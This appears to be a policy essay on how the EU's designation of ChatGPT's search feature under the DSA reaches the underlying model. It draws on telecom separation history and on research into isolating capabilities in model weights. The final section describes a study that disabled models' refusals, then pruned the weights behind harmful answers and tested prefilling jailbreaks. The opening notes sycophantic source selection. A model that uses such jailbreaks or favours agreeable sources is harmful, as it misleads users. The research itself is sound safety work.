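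Suppose the model tends to agree with users too readily. If someone asks about a diet pill and the model searches, it could therefore pick out pages that favour the pill. That is a risk of the search service, so OpenAI has to assess it. Retraining the model to correct this tendency would probably also change how it talks to a lonely teenager, so the duty would affect conversation without formally covering it. But if the teenager becomes dependent on the chatbot over months of conversation without a single search, OpenAI would have to assess that harm only if the chat function itself is a related system, or if Article 34 covers every risk that the model creates anywhere.

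The second of these goes too far. OpenAI also sells access to its models to other companies, which build them into their own products. If every risk from the model counted, designating ChatGPT's search feature would regulate all of those products too, but the DSA's recitals limit the rules to services that fall within the Act. So a risk must have some connection with the designated service. Chat is more closely connected to search than another company's coding tool is, because chat and search share a window, an account and a conversation history. The Commission has also examined a chatbot as part of a larger service before, when it opened an investigation in January 2026 into Grok within X, which it had already designated as a platform. But people were using Grok inside a network built for spreading content.

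Based on the text alone, OpenAI must assess how the model behaves in search, including behaviour that also appears elsewhere. The text leaves open whether OpenAI must also assess conversations that involve no search, and the Commission could argue that it must. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now wants the Commission to make that argument. He told Politico that the designation is a chance to examine ChatGPT's design as a product, as the Commission has done with addictive design at Meta.

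Lorente and Gardhouse, who wrote before the decision, offer the broadest reading. They would treat an answer from memory as a kind of search, partly because the model retrieves facts from its weights in a way that resembles an index lookup. They cite research showing that a fairly simple mathematical operation on the model's internal state can approximate this retrieval for many factual questions.

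Their reading would protect users much more consistently, but it has the least support in the text. The DSA's definition requires searches of websites, and a model does not search any when it answers from memory. The AI Act recital they rely on covers a chatbot only to the extent that it searches.

Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that part of ChatGPT is an online platform. Paying users can build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and documents, and publish them for any registered user to find. A published custom GPT resembles other user-made content much more closely than a private chat does. The Commission did not designate ChatGPT as a platform, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Europeans use custom GPTs.

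The Next Web suggests that the platform label would have benefited OpenAI, because platforms enjoy a "safe harbour", meaning that they are generally not liable for what their users post. This is the outlet's interpretation, not a reason the Commission gave, and it assumes that search engines lack the same protection. If search engines are a type of hosting service, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, OpenAI could claim that protection under the search label too. It would still have to show that text written by its own model is someone else's content.

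### Counting the users of one feature

A separate problem with the threshold is how to count the users of a feature they do not choose to use. Article 3(q) of the DSA counts people as active users of a search engine if they have submitted a query and seen information "indexed and presented" on its interface. Lorente and Gardhouse quote the phrase once with "and" and once with "or". The Act has "and", which matters because ChatGPT presents all of its answers but takes only some from an index.

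Everyone who types a query into Google counts as a user of its search engine, but a ChatGPT user counts only if the model runs a search in response to a query. OpenAI therefore has to use its logs to count the accounts for which the model issued at least one search call during the month. Each person counts once, regardless of how many searched answers they get or whether they meant to trigger a search.

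The number of search users therefore depends much less than one might expect on how often the model searches. If the model searches on a share *p* of prompts, and a user sends *n* prompts in a month, the chance that the user gets at least one searched answer is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at a recent estimate of 34.5%, the chance is 35% for one prompt, 88% for five and over 98% for ten. The formula is too simple because it treats every prompt as equally likely to trigger a search, and someone who uses ChatGPT only to fix code might go months without triggering one. But most regular users with varied questions will count as search users.

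Lorente and Gardhouse would count every user without using the log, partly because the model triggers searches automatically and the feature is available to all. But Article 3(q) requires a person to have seen indexed information, not just to have had access to a search feature.

### How often ChatGPT searches

The 46% figure that Lorente and Gardhouse give for the share of queries that involve search is out of date, and their citation for it appears to be wrong. They cite "Kelly, 2025", which their reference list identifies as a Forbes column about company culture. They probably meant Brenna Kelly, whom Search Engine Land names as the author of a report by Semrush, a company that sells search-marketing software.

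The report used 80 million lines of clickstream data, which are records of the pages people visit and the links they click, from the second half of 2024 (Semrush, 2025). ChatGPT's search feature officially launched on 31 October that year, so the 46% reflects little more than its first two months. Semrush later repeated the analysis with over a billion lines of American data. The share had fallen to 34.5% by February 2026, according to Goodwin's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*, published on a site that Semrush owns.

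Even this figure varied over the period, from 15% to 66.3%, according to MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat*. MediaPost also describes it as a share of sessions, while Goodwin describes it as a share of queries, and a session can contain many queries. Other companies get very different results with other prompts. cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study* (2026), from a firm that sells data on chatbot answers, found that ChatGPT ran searches for 86.5% of commercial prompts and 0.9% of informational ones. It also cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that only 7% of American responses carry citations.

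These estimates matter more for the scope of the duties than for the threshold. If the duties cover only answers that use search, they might apply to a third of what people ask ChatGPT, or far less, and the share could change whenever OpenAI updates a model. The number of search users can keep growing even while that share falls. OpenAI's count of these users rose by 32% between its October 2025 report and the designation.

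### When a company cannot tell its users apart

OpenAI can count its search users because its software records each search. In a case brought by the online fashion shop Zalando, the EU's General Court set out a rule in September 2025 for companies without such records.

Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform, because it involves storing information that other people provide. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them should count, which would have put it below the threshold. It derived that figure from the other sellers' share of sales by value.

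The court rejected this argument, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains. A share of sales was the wrong measure because anyone who sees information from an outside seller counts as a user of the platform, whether or not they buy anything. Zalando also could not identify who had seen such information. When it and another seller offered the same product, the site showed a single page, and shoppers found out who the seller was only after choosing a size. The Commission was therefore entitled to treat all 83 million as exposed.

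Applied to chatbots, the ruling means that a company does not benefit from blending search into its product so thoroughly that it cannot tell who used search. Under the DSA's exception for minor features, by contrast, inseparability helps the company. As long as OpenAI has reliable logs of search use, the ruling does not support counting every ChatGPT user. It would support counting them all if answers from the model's memory also counted as search, because OpenAI has no log of which users were looking for information and which were just chatting.

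The court also treated the user count and the scope of the duties as separate questions. It confirmed that Zalando is not a platform when it sells its own goods, even though people who bought only those goods counted towards the threshold. By the same reasoning, a regulator could count all of a chatbot's users without applying the search rules to all of its conversations.

The ruling may not be final. Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*.

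### How much the counting method matters

The threshold of 45 million is 28% of the 159.1 million users that OpenAI declared, so a court could strike out more than two thirds of the count and ChatGPT would still be above it. Other services are much closer to the threshold. The table uses the figures that were on the Commission's list when ChatGPT was designated, as PPC Land reports them, except for the WhatsApp Channels figure, which dates from that service's own designation in January.

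| Service | Declared monthly EU users | Share of the count it could lose before falling below 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 364 million | 88% |
| ChatGPT | 159.1 million | 72% |
| Bing | 119 million | 62% |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | 21% |
| WhatsApp Channels | 51.7 million | 13% |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | 3% |

Some reports give 46.8 million for WhatsApp Channels, which was Meta's average for the second half of 2024. The 51.7 million figure was its average for the first half of 2025. A 4% drop from the earlier figure would have put Channels below the threshold.

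Companies declare their own user numbers, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the methods behind them. To divide up the annual fee that designated services pay for their own supervision, the Commission instead estimated their users with data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, according to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). Garot argues in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* that the court's recent rulings should oblige the Commission to set one method for every purpose.

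A company can also leave the top tier if its user numbers fall. The Commission ended the designation of the adult site Stripchat in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. OpenAI would find it very difficult to leave the tier by making ChatGPT search less. If every user sent 30 prompts a month, the formula above implies that cutting search users to 28% of the total would mean searching on only about 1% of prompts, which would make the search feature almost useless.

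For a smaller chatbot, the counting method could decide whether the extra duties apply. Suppose one has 60 million users in the EU, and 40 million of them see an answer based on a web search in a typical month. The company is below the threshold if it counts from its logs, but above it if it has no usable logs or if answers from memory count as search. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission can settle the method in a delegated act, a detailed rule that supplements the DSA.

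## What telecom regulators learned from separating services on a shared network

In the 1960s, American telephone companies began using computers to process customers' data as well as to connect their calls, which put regulated and unregulated services on the same equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, had to decide which of these activities its telephone rules covered. It worked on the question for about forty years, mainly in three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. Regulators in Britain, New Zealand and elsewhere later tried a different remedy, reorganising the telephone company itself.

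### Sorting services by what the computer did

The telephone rules covered common carriers, companies that must serve everyone on the same terms. A carrier filed its prices and conditions with the FCC in a document called a tariff. Data processing was a new business with many competitors, and the FCC wanted to keep it free of such rules. But it worried about AT&T, which owned most of the country's telephone network. AT&T could shift some of the costs of a data-processing business onto its telephone customers, who had no other provider, or give rival data processors worse lines than it gave itself.

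The FCC's first inquiry began in 1966 and produced rules in 1971. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court, later summarised them in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982). The FCC treated a service as communications, and applied the telephone rules, if the computer was switching messages or circuits, but not if it was processing data. For "hybrid" services that did both, the FCC decided case by case which function predominated.

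This test was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. Jamison and Sichter (2008), in *Business Separation in Telecommunications*, attribute this to the microprocessor, which spread computing from central machines to every part of the network. A terminal on a customer's desk could now both process and send data, and there was no stable answer to which was its main function. Companies could not tell in advance whether the FCC would regulate a new product, and in 1976 the FCC began reconsidering the test.

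The European Commission also calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but under the DSA it only had to decide whether ChatGPT has a search function that meets the definition, not whether search is its main function. A main-function test would not work for a chatbot, because the answer would differ from user to user and might change with every new model.

### Basic and enhanced services

In 1980 the FCC began classifying services by whether the customer's information came out as it went in, rather than by the kind of processing involved. A "basic" service offered a "pure transmission capability" that was "virtually transparent" to what the customer sent. An "enhanced" service changed the information, supplied different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. A telephone call was basic, and voice mail was enhanced. A call remained basic however many computers the carrier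 used to route it, because the words arrived unaltered.

This was a much better test because an outsider could apply it by comparing what went in one end of the line with what came out the other. It still didn't settle how to treat services that combined transmission with processing. The FCC thought it could regulate either all of them or none. It chose none, partly because the market for them was competitive, and classified them all as enhanced services.

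Several companies and state regulators challenged the decision, and in 1982 the D.C. Circuit upheld it in full. Some challengers argued that certain enhanced services were really common carriage, so the law required the FCC to regulate them. The court replied that the FCC did not have to identify and regulate these services if it could not feasibly separate them from the rest. An agency may turn to more useful work once the difficulty of isolating the regulated activities outweighs the benefit of regulating them. The court called this approval "a very narrow one" and relied on the other safeguards the FCC had put in place.

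The main safeguard was a separate subsidiary for AT&T, the company with the most power to abuse its network. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through this subsidiary. The FCC's *Computer III Remand Proceedings* (1990) lists what had to be separate:

- The subsidiary could not own transmission lines and had to buy transmission from AT&T at the tariff price, as its competitors did.
- It needed its own officers, accounts and marketing, and its own staff for operations, installation and maintenance.
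- AT&T's regulated companies could not write software for it, and it could not write software for them.
- When AT&T gave it certain information about changes to the network, AT&T had to publish that information too.

The FCC managed without a precise line between the types of combined service because it focused on the relationship between the network and everything that used it.

### From separation to rules of conduct

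In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust case, and the FCC applied the subsidiary rule to these Bell companies as well. Two years later, in the third inquiry, it concluded that the drawbacks of separation outweighed its benefits. The companies had to duplicate buildings and staff, and they could not design or sell a basic and an enhanced service together. The FCC let them integrate the two services if they followed rules about how they treated competitors.

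The FCC's *Computer III Further Remand Proceedings* (1998) describes two stages of regulation. In the first, a Bell company that wanted to launch an enhanced service had to file a plan showing that competitors would get the same underlying network services as its own business. The plan covered nine points, including installation, repair and the date competitors would get access. In the second stage, the company had to divide its network into building blocks and sell them individually, including blocks that its own services did not use. It would then no longer need approval for each new service.

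The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled on this scheme three times. In 1990 it accepted that separation had raised prices and kept some services off the market. But it overturned the change because the FCC had not shown that accounting rules would stop the Bell companies from charging telephone customers for the costs of other businesses. The FCC then strengthened those rules. Outside auditors checked how each company divided its costs, and FCC staff compared the companies with one another. In reviews in 1989 and 1990, the staff had already removed about $214 million from telephone companies' proposed charges because those costs belonged to the wiring inside customers' buildings, which was an unregulated business.

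The court upheld the companies' building-block plans in 1993 but remarked that the FCC had scaled back its ambitions. In 1994 it accepted the improved accounting rules but again overturned part of the scheme, because the FCC had approved plans that fell short of the "fundamental unbundling" it originally promised and had not explained why they were enough. Regulators had found a workable way to divide the companies' costs, but after eight years they had not settled how finely to divide the network.

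The FCC went back to approving plans service by service. By 2001, a Bell company could choose between the separate subsidiary and the conduct rules, according to *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete*, a 2001 guide by Cannon, an FCC lawyer. In 2005 the FCC released the Bell companies from both requirements for broadband internet access over telephone lines.

### When one added element changes the whole service

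The FCC's decision not to regulate enhanced services gave companies an incentive to add a little processing to a plain transmission service, because the whole package might then escape the telephone rules.

Some companies, known as "value-added networks", leased lines from carriers and sold data transmission together with protocol conversion, which translates between the formats that different computers use. Regulators classed protocol conversion as an enhanced service. Under what lawyers called the contamination theory, the conversion "contaminated" the transmission sold with it, so the entire service counted as enhanced.

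AT&T claimed the same treatment for a data service called InterSpan, which sent customers' data across its network in packets called frames. The FCC's *Independent Data Communications Manufacturers Association, Inc* (1995) rejected the claim. According to the equipment makers who brought the case, only about 10% of InterSpan's customers bought conversion, and AT&T charged for it separately. AT&T also argued that its network changed customers' data because it altered the address information at the front of each frame and sometimes discarded frames. The FCC answered that the network left the data inside each frame untouched, and that discarding frames in heavy traffic was part of moving data efficiently.

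The FCC's broader concern was that if contamination applied to companies that owned their networks, AT&T could free any basic service from regulation by combining it with an enhanced one. The FCC therefore applied the contamination theory only to companies that leased their lines. AT&T could still sell the combined package, but it also had to offer the plain transmission separately under a tariff.

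US West, one of the Bell companies, objected that the theory let some companies avoid regulation by doing what the rules forbade others to do. That is a fair description, but the rules treated the companies differently because AT&T could keep others off the network and a leasing company could not. The leasing company's supplier already had a duty to offer the basic service to everyone.

The same question arises when a chatbot searches the web and then writes its own answer. A company might argue that the model changes the search results so much that the product is no longer search. The DSA leaves little room for this argument because it covers search results in any format. Elsewhere, drafters could follow the FCC and deny the exemption to the company that controls the underlying component.

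### Cars, pizzas and dog leashes

Ten years after the InterSpan decision, integration did free a service from the telephone rules. That service was internet access sold by cable companies over their own wires. Congress had by then written the distinction between basic and enhanced services into law, as "telecommunications services" and "information services", and the FCC had decided that cable internet was only an information service. In *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005), the Supreme Court considered whether cable companies also "offered" the transmission that carried it, which would make the transmission subject to common-carrier rules.

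The majority compared internet access to a car, since it would be odd to say that a car dealer also offers engines. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared it to pizza sold with delivery or puppies sold with leashes, where the customer plainly gets two things. The majority replied that people can collect a pizza themselves and can own a dog without buying a leash, but cannot have internet access without a connection. It also noted that customers always used the connection together with the processing, and concluded that the FCC could reasonably treat the two as one product.

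The companies opposing the FCC warned that a telephone company could now escape regulation by adding voice mail. The Supreme Court disagreed because a telephone call works almost exactly the same way with or without voice mail. The test is therefore how much the regulated function depends on the other one, so selling the two together is not enough to escape regulation.

Whether a chatbot's functions can be separated depends on which one is removed. An administrator can turn off ChatGPT's web search and it will still write a poem, so search is separable, like the leash. But nobody can use ChatGPT's search without the model, so the model is a necessary part of search, like the engine. A duty on search can therefore exclude poems but must still cover the model.

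The majority in *Brand X* held only that the FCC's reading of the law was permissible, under a doctrine called *Chevron* that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. This left open how the law should classify broadband. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, thought the FCC was within its powers "perhaps just barely". The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed itself in 2017, and reversed itself again in 2024. Over that period, the wording of the definitions stayed the same and the technology changed relatively little. The main changes were in who ran the FCC and whether they wanted net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic.

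In 2024, the Supreme Court abandoned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit appeals court decided for itself what the law meant and struck down the latest net neutrality order. It held that broadband providers offer only an information service because they give customers the capability to retrieve information, even when someone else stores that information. An American agency that wanted to regulate part of a chatbot under an old definition would now have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one, but a company would have less reason to fear that the next administration would reclassify its service.

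### Status follows the activity

A company can also be a common carrier for one of its services and not for another. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive practices, but it has no power over common carriers. The FTC sued AT&T's mobile business for slowing the connections of customers who had paid for unlimited data. AT&T replied that it was a common carrier because it sold telephone calls, so the FTC had no authority over any part of its business.

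In 2016 three judges of the Ninth Circuit ruled that a company's status as a common carrier exempted it from FTC regulation, even for its other services. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC* reports that both the FTC and the FCC saw a potential gap in which neither agency could police much of what telephone companies did. A larger panel of the same court reversed the ruling in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2018), holding that the exemption depends on the company's activity, not its status. Wiley Connect's *Ninth Circuit Upholds FTC Authority Over IoT-Related Services* quotes the holding that common carriers are exempt "only to the extent that they engage in common-carriage activity".

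The EU's General Court took a similar approach to Zalando, which counts as a platform when other sellers use its site but not when it sells its own stock. Under this principle, designating ChatGPT as a search engine would not bring OpenAI's coding tools under the search rules or exempt them from other laws. The principle is harder to apply to ChatGPT than to AT&T because calls and mobile data are different services with different records, while a single chatbot reply can contain both a search result and text the model generated from its training.

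### Separating the company instead of the service

The separate subsidiary was one of several ways to divide a telephone company. Jamison and Sichter distinguish four degrees of separation. The table lists them, along with what each would mean for a chatbot company's search business.

| Degree | Telecom example | The same degree applied to a chatbot's search |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | AT&T and its local companies, from 1984 | An unrelated company runs search |
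| Structural | AT&T's subsidiary for enhanced services, under the 1980 rules | A subsidiary runs search and pays a published price to use the model |
| Functional | BT and Openreach, under the 2005 agreement | A division of the company runs search, with its own managers, staff and targets |
| Accounting | The Bell companies' cost rules, under the third inquiry | The company keeps separate records of search's costs and users |

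In all four rows, search could still run on the same weights as everything else.

The best-known case of functional separation is that of BT, Britain's former state monopoly. BT owned nearly all the lines between local exchanges and people's homes, and competitors complained that it served its own retail business first. In September 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, accepted legally binding undertakings from BT in place of a full competition inquiry that might have led to a breakup. BT put the local network into a division called Openreach, with its own management, brand and staff incentives.

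Openreach had to supply competitors and BT's own retail business with the same products, at the same prices, through the same ordering systems. Regulators call this "equivalence of inputs". It makes discrimination harder because a fault in the ordering system hurts BT's sales too. The Equality of Access Board, a committee with a majority of independent members, checked compliance and published reports.

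After a review in 2016, Ofcom concluded that this arrangement still let BT favour its own retail business when deciding where to invest in the network. BT agreed in 2017 to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board of mostly independent members. About 31,000 employees moved to the new company in 2018. BT Group still owns Openreach, and Ofcom set up a unit to monitor whether Openreach acts independently. In 2017 Ofcom also fined BT £42 million for cutting the compensation it owed other telecom companies for late installations of high-speed business lines. The breach took place while the 2005 undertakings were in force.

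EU law treats functional separation as a last resort. Under Article 77 of the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, a national regulator can order a telecom company to put its wholesale network business into an independently run unit. Before doing so, the regulator must show that ordinary remedies, such as price controls and access rules, have failed and that serious competition problems persist. It must also show that competing networks are unlikely to appear within a reasonable time, assess the effect on investment and the workforce, and get the European Commission's approval. Its plan must include a monitoring programme with an annual report and rules to keep the unit's staff independent.

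New Zealand went further than Britain. From 2008 the law required Telecom New Zealand to run its local network, wholesale business and retail business as three separate units, and an independent group oversaw compliance. In 2011 the network business, Chorus, became an independent company with its own shareholders, while the rest of Telecom kept the retail customers and later took the name Spark. The immediate reason for the split was that the government was subsidising a national fibre network and would not let Telecom take part as an integrated company. The split ended most of the 2008 arrangements after less than four years.

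### What separation cost and what it gained

Jamison and Sichter conclude from the American record that separation "lowers efficiency and delays innovation", and that rules of conduct work better. Their most precise evidence comes from the economist James Prieger, who compared services introduced under the FCC's stricter rules with those introduced while the rules had temporarily lapsed after the court rulings. He estimates that the Bell companies introduced 60% to 99% more enhanced services during the lapse than they would have under the stricter rules. He also estimates that they would have introduced 62% more from 1987 to 1997 if the stricter rules had been absent throughout.

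These effects are large, but Prieger measured the effect of having to get a plan approved before launching each service, a requirement the FCC had introduced to replace the separate subsidiary. Approval took more than 200 days on average. Jamison and Sichter call the process "an evolving separation plan", but it was a rule of conduct, the type of remedy they prefer, rather than separation in the usual sense. The estimates are therefore good evidence against requiring advance approval for each new service, but much weaker evidence against requiring separate companies. They are also based on the number of services, not on how useful each one was.

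Two American states offer more direct evidence on separate subsidiaries. In Rochester, New York, the local telephone company volunteered to split its network from its retail business in 1995. It then missed its service targets in two successive years and paid more than $1 million in fines. Competitors still found it hard to win customers. By 2005 the company had lost about 23% of its lines, while Verizon, which had not split in the same way, had lost about 25% of its lines in the state. This rough comparison suggests that separation made little difference.

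In 1999 Pennsylvania's state regulator ordered Verizon to separate and expected the work to take a year. Verizon put the cost at about $800 million, plus $200 million a year, compared with annual revenue in the state of about $4.4 billion. Verizon opposed the order, so its estimate may be high. The regulator came to think that a separated company would need just as much supervision as before, and it gave up the plan in 2001. The case shows how hard separation is to design, but not what it would have achieved.

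The case for separation rests mainly on Britain and New Zealand. In 2005 competitors were using their own equipment on only about a hundred thousand of BT's lines. Three years later they were using it on millions, and British households could choose among several large broadband companies. In New Zealand, the subsidised fibre network reached about 87% of the population by the end of 2022. Neither result isolates the effect of separation, because Ofcom had also forced down the price of renting BT's lines, and New Zealand's government put more than a billion dollars into the fibre project. Still, this growth is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Jamison and Sichter's claim, that separation holds an industry back wherever regulators try it.

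Jamison and Sichter may also be too optimistic about conduct rules. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, American telephone companies had to give competitors access to parts of their networks, and courts overturned or sent back the FCC's first three attempts to list those parts. Separation and conduct rules both led to years of argument about where one part of the network ended and another began.

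### Where the comparison with AI fails

The 1980 telecom rules regulated the shared network but not the services that ran on it. The closest AI equivalent would be a duty on a model's shared weights, with no special rules for search or coding. A duty on AI search does the reverse, since it regulates one service and not the weights.

The FCC could regulate the shared layer with a short rule because that layer only had to deliver information unchanged. A language model produces something different from what the user typed, so every chatbot answer would be an enhanced service under the FCC's 1980 definitions. Those definitions would therefore not separate search from a model's other capabilities, such as writing poems.

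A telephone company could escape a duty on plain service by adding processing to it, whereas a chatbot company would try to escape a duty on search by removing the search and letting the model answer from memory. The FCC's remedy in the InterSpan case, an order to sell the plain service separately, would not help, because people would still ask the chatbot even if the company offered a plain list of web links next to it.

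The telecom rules also had a different purpose, which was to stop a company from overcharging captive customers and treating competitors unfairly. Both problems arise in dealings between two parts of a company, so it makes sense to require the parts to deal at arm's length and to monitor those dealings. A wrong answer about a medicine does not arise that way. If OpenAI moved search into a subsidiary with its own officers and accounts, and the subsidiary used the same model, it would give the same wrong answer. Some forms of separation could make safety worse. AT&T's companies were barred from writing software for one another, and the same rule here would stop the engineers who found a fault in the model from fixing it for the search subsidiary.

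Competition rules also have a built-in standard, which is whether competitors get the same treatment as the company's own retail business. Competitors have a strong reason to complain when they are treated worse. Equipment makers brought the InterSpan case, and rival broadband companies kept pressuring BT. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was bad, so a safety regulator has to look for failures itself. It also has to set its own standard for a good answer.

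The last difference is that a telephone network has places where engineers can divide it, while a model's weights have none by default. A telephone line ends at a wiring frame in the local exchange, where a technician can move it to another company's equipment. A telephone plugs into a socket, so when the FCC ordered carriers to sell telephones separately from the line, customers could buy one from anybody. Even InterSpan's data frames held the address in one place and the customer's data in another. Engineers will have to learn from experiments, rather than from telecom history, whether they can find or create such divisions in weights.

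### Which lessons carry over

A chatbot has some interfaces outside the model's weights, such as tool calls. Equivalence of inputs would work well there for promoting fair competition. For example, a regulator could require Google to give other companies' chatbots the same access to its search engine as it gives Gemini. A regulator concerned with safety could use the same interface to check which pages the model received, but not how the model used them.

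Separate records are the cheapest form of separation and the most likely to be useful. In 1990 a court found the FCC's accounting rules inadequate, but it accepted them after the FCC strengthened them. FCC staff also caught misallocated costs that the Bell companies had not corrected. A chatbot company that already uses its logs to count search users could also keep separate test results for answers that use search, without reorganising its business or changing its model. Outside auditors could check these records, as they did for the Bell companies.

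The FCC's distinction between owners and lessees would also be worth keeping, though for a different reason. The FCC treated AT&T more strictly because AT&T controlled a network that others needed. In AI, the distinction would matter because the company that trained a model can change its weights, while a company that rents the model can usually adjust only the filters, instructions and choice of tools. It therefore makes sense to require the company that trained the model to correct its behaviour in search. The company renting it could be required to test the model and to stop using it for search if it fails.

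The voice-mail test from *Brand X* could help a regulator decide what a duty on one function should cover. The regulator would switch off a neighbouring function and see whether the regulated one still works much the same. If ChatGPT's image generator were switched off, its search answers would presumably stay the same, so an assessment of search could leave the generator out. If OpenAI replaced the underlying model, the search answers would change, so the assessment has to include the model. The test works only for parts that someone can switch off or replace, which excludes most of what the model has learned.

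Prieger's results are a reason not to require approval for every change. Several AI companies now release new models more often than every 200 days, so a regulator working at the FCC's pace would still be reviewing one model when the next was ready. A company could instead test its search answers before each release and report the results, and the regulator could intervene afterwards. But a harmful version could reach the public before the regulator acted. For a capability that could cause very serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the delay from requiring approval might be worth accepting.

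The 1982 ruling also suggests that a regulator needs a substitute rule if it can't isolate the function at all. The FCC could stop sorting combined services because it still had its rules on AT&T as a company. A regulator that gave up on separating search from conversation could, for example, place a duty on the whole chatbot or on the developer. How soon it would have to give up depends on how far engineers can separate one capability from another inside the model.

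## Testing whether the capability can be separated inside the model

Researchers can measure how entangled two capabilities are by lowering a model's score on one and recording how far its score on the other falls. If a change cuts a model's virology score by 90% and its general biology score by only 2%, the two are nearly separate in that model, whereas a 60% fall in general biology would show that they are heavily entangled. The result depends partly on the method, because a more careful change might do less damage. It also depends on the tests, because the change may have weakened a skill that nobody measured.

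### Comparing scores across many models

Someone without access to a model's weights can start with published scores and check whether models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, also do well on others. The usual tool is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain the pattern. In the simplest version, each model has a single level of general ability, *g*, and its score on a benchmark is λ*g* plus a remainder specific to that benchmark, where λ is the benchmark's loading. If the scores are standardised, λ² is the share of the variance in that benchmark's scores explained by general ability.

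*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every loading was above 0.76. Since 0.76² is about 0.58, general ability explained more than half of the variation on each benchmark. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also found that one factor explained 75% of the variation, across eight tests in Danish. But an earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors rather than one, roughly comprehension, reasoning and predicting text.

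Some recent results are also evidence against a single factor. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of multilingual tests, found that in one group of tests a model's particular strengths and weaknesses on individual benchmarks typically moved its score by about 12 points, and its overall level moved it by about 6. The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, because a sample will show a large common factor if its models range from very weak to very strong, but not if they are nearly equal.

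Even a very strong common factor would not show that capabilities share weights. If a company had separate models for chemistry and law and doubled its spending on both every year, the models' scores would rise together although they shared no weights. Real developers also improve many skills at once when they use more data and computing power. Conversely, two skills could share weights and still correlate poorly if some companies trained hard on one of them and others did not. A regulator can use the common factor to predict that a much better general model will probably be better at virology too, but finding out whether virology can change on its own requires changing a model.

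### Removing the weights behind one capability

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for the ability to write harmful answers, such as malware or instructions for hurting someone. They mainly used three downloadable Llama and Qwen models, which have about 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

These models normally refuse harmful requests, so the researchers first disabled the refusals and collected each model's answers to 412 such requests. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers, using the score

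I = W × ∂L/∂W

Here W is the weight, and L is the loss, a number that is low when the model is likely to produce the harmful answer. The gradient, ∂L/∂W, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, so setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.4, then I is −0.2, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.2. The higher loss means the harmful answer is less likely, so the weight was contributing to it.

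Many such weights also matter for ordinary work, so the researchers scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and spared those that ranked high. They set the remaining top-ranked weights to zero, which is called pruning. This affected 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

The researchers tested the pruned models with jailbreaks, techniques for getting around safety training. One, prefilling, starts the model's reply with the opening words of a compliant answer. In the Llama model, pruning could cut the harmfulness of answers under prefilling by 92% while lowering accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, by at most five percentage points from a baseline of 69%. Mathematics and coding scores were also mostly preserved, and the largest loss was in following instructions. Removing the same number of similar-sized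 weights at random had almost no effect, so the result depended on which weights the researchers chose.

Pruning the weights identified from one type of harm also affected the others. For example, pruning based on malware answers alone greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These models seem to use some of the same weights for different types of forbidden answers, and to have no separate part for malware.

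The method separated harmful writing fairly cleanly but failed to isolate general knowledge. When the researchers used it to remove the weights behind TriviaQA answers, the model's ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to its factual accuracy. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a method that isolates one capability will isolate another.

Training also seems to have made harmful writing separable. Orgad and colleagues compared successive published versions of OLMo-3-7B. Pruning that lowered the TriviaQA score by at most five points reduced harmful answers by 37% after basic pre-training, and by 98% after a later stage that trained the model to prefer acceptable answers to unacceptable ones. The researchers caution that they did not control the training, so something else in the later stages may have contributed. Separation also varied with model size. Among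 the Qwen models, they could not separate harmful writing at all in the model with 1.5 billion weights, and separated it best in those with 14 and 32 billion. This is encouraging for larger commercial models, though the trend may not continue.

### Small overlaps and large side effects

Orgad and colleagues also compared four abilities related to harm: writing a harmful answer, refusing a request, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting whether it is. They listed the most important weights for each ability and measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two 100-weight lists share six weights, the index is 6/194, or about 0.03.

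Every pair of lists had an index below 0.033. That is a small overlap, but two random selections of 0.001% of a model's weights would have an index of only about 0.000005.

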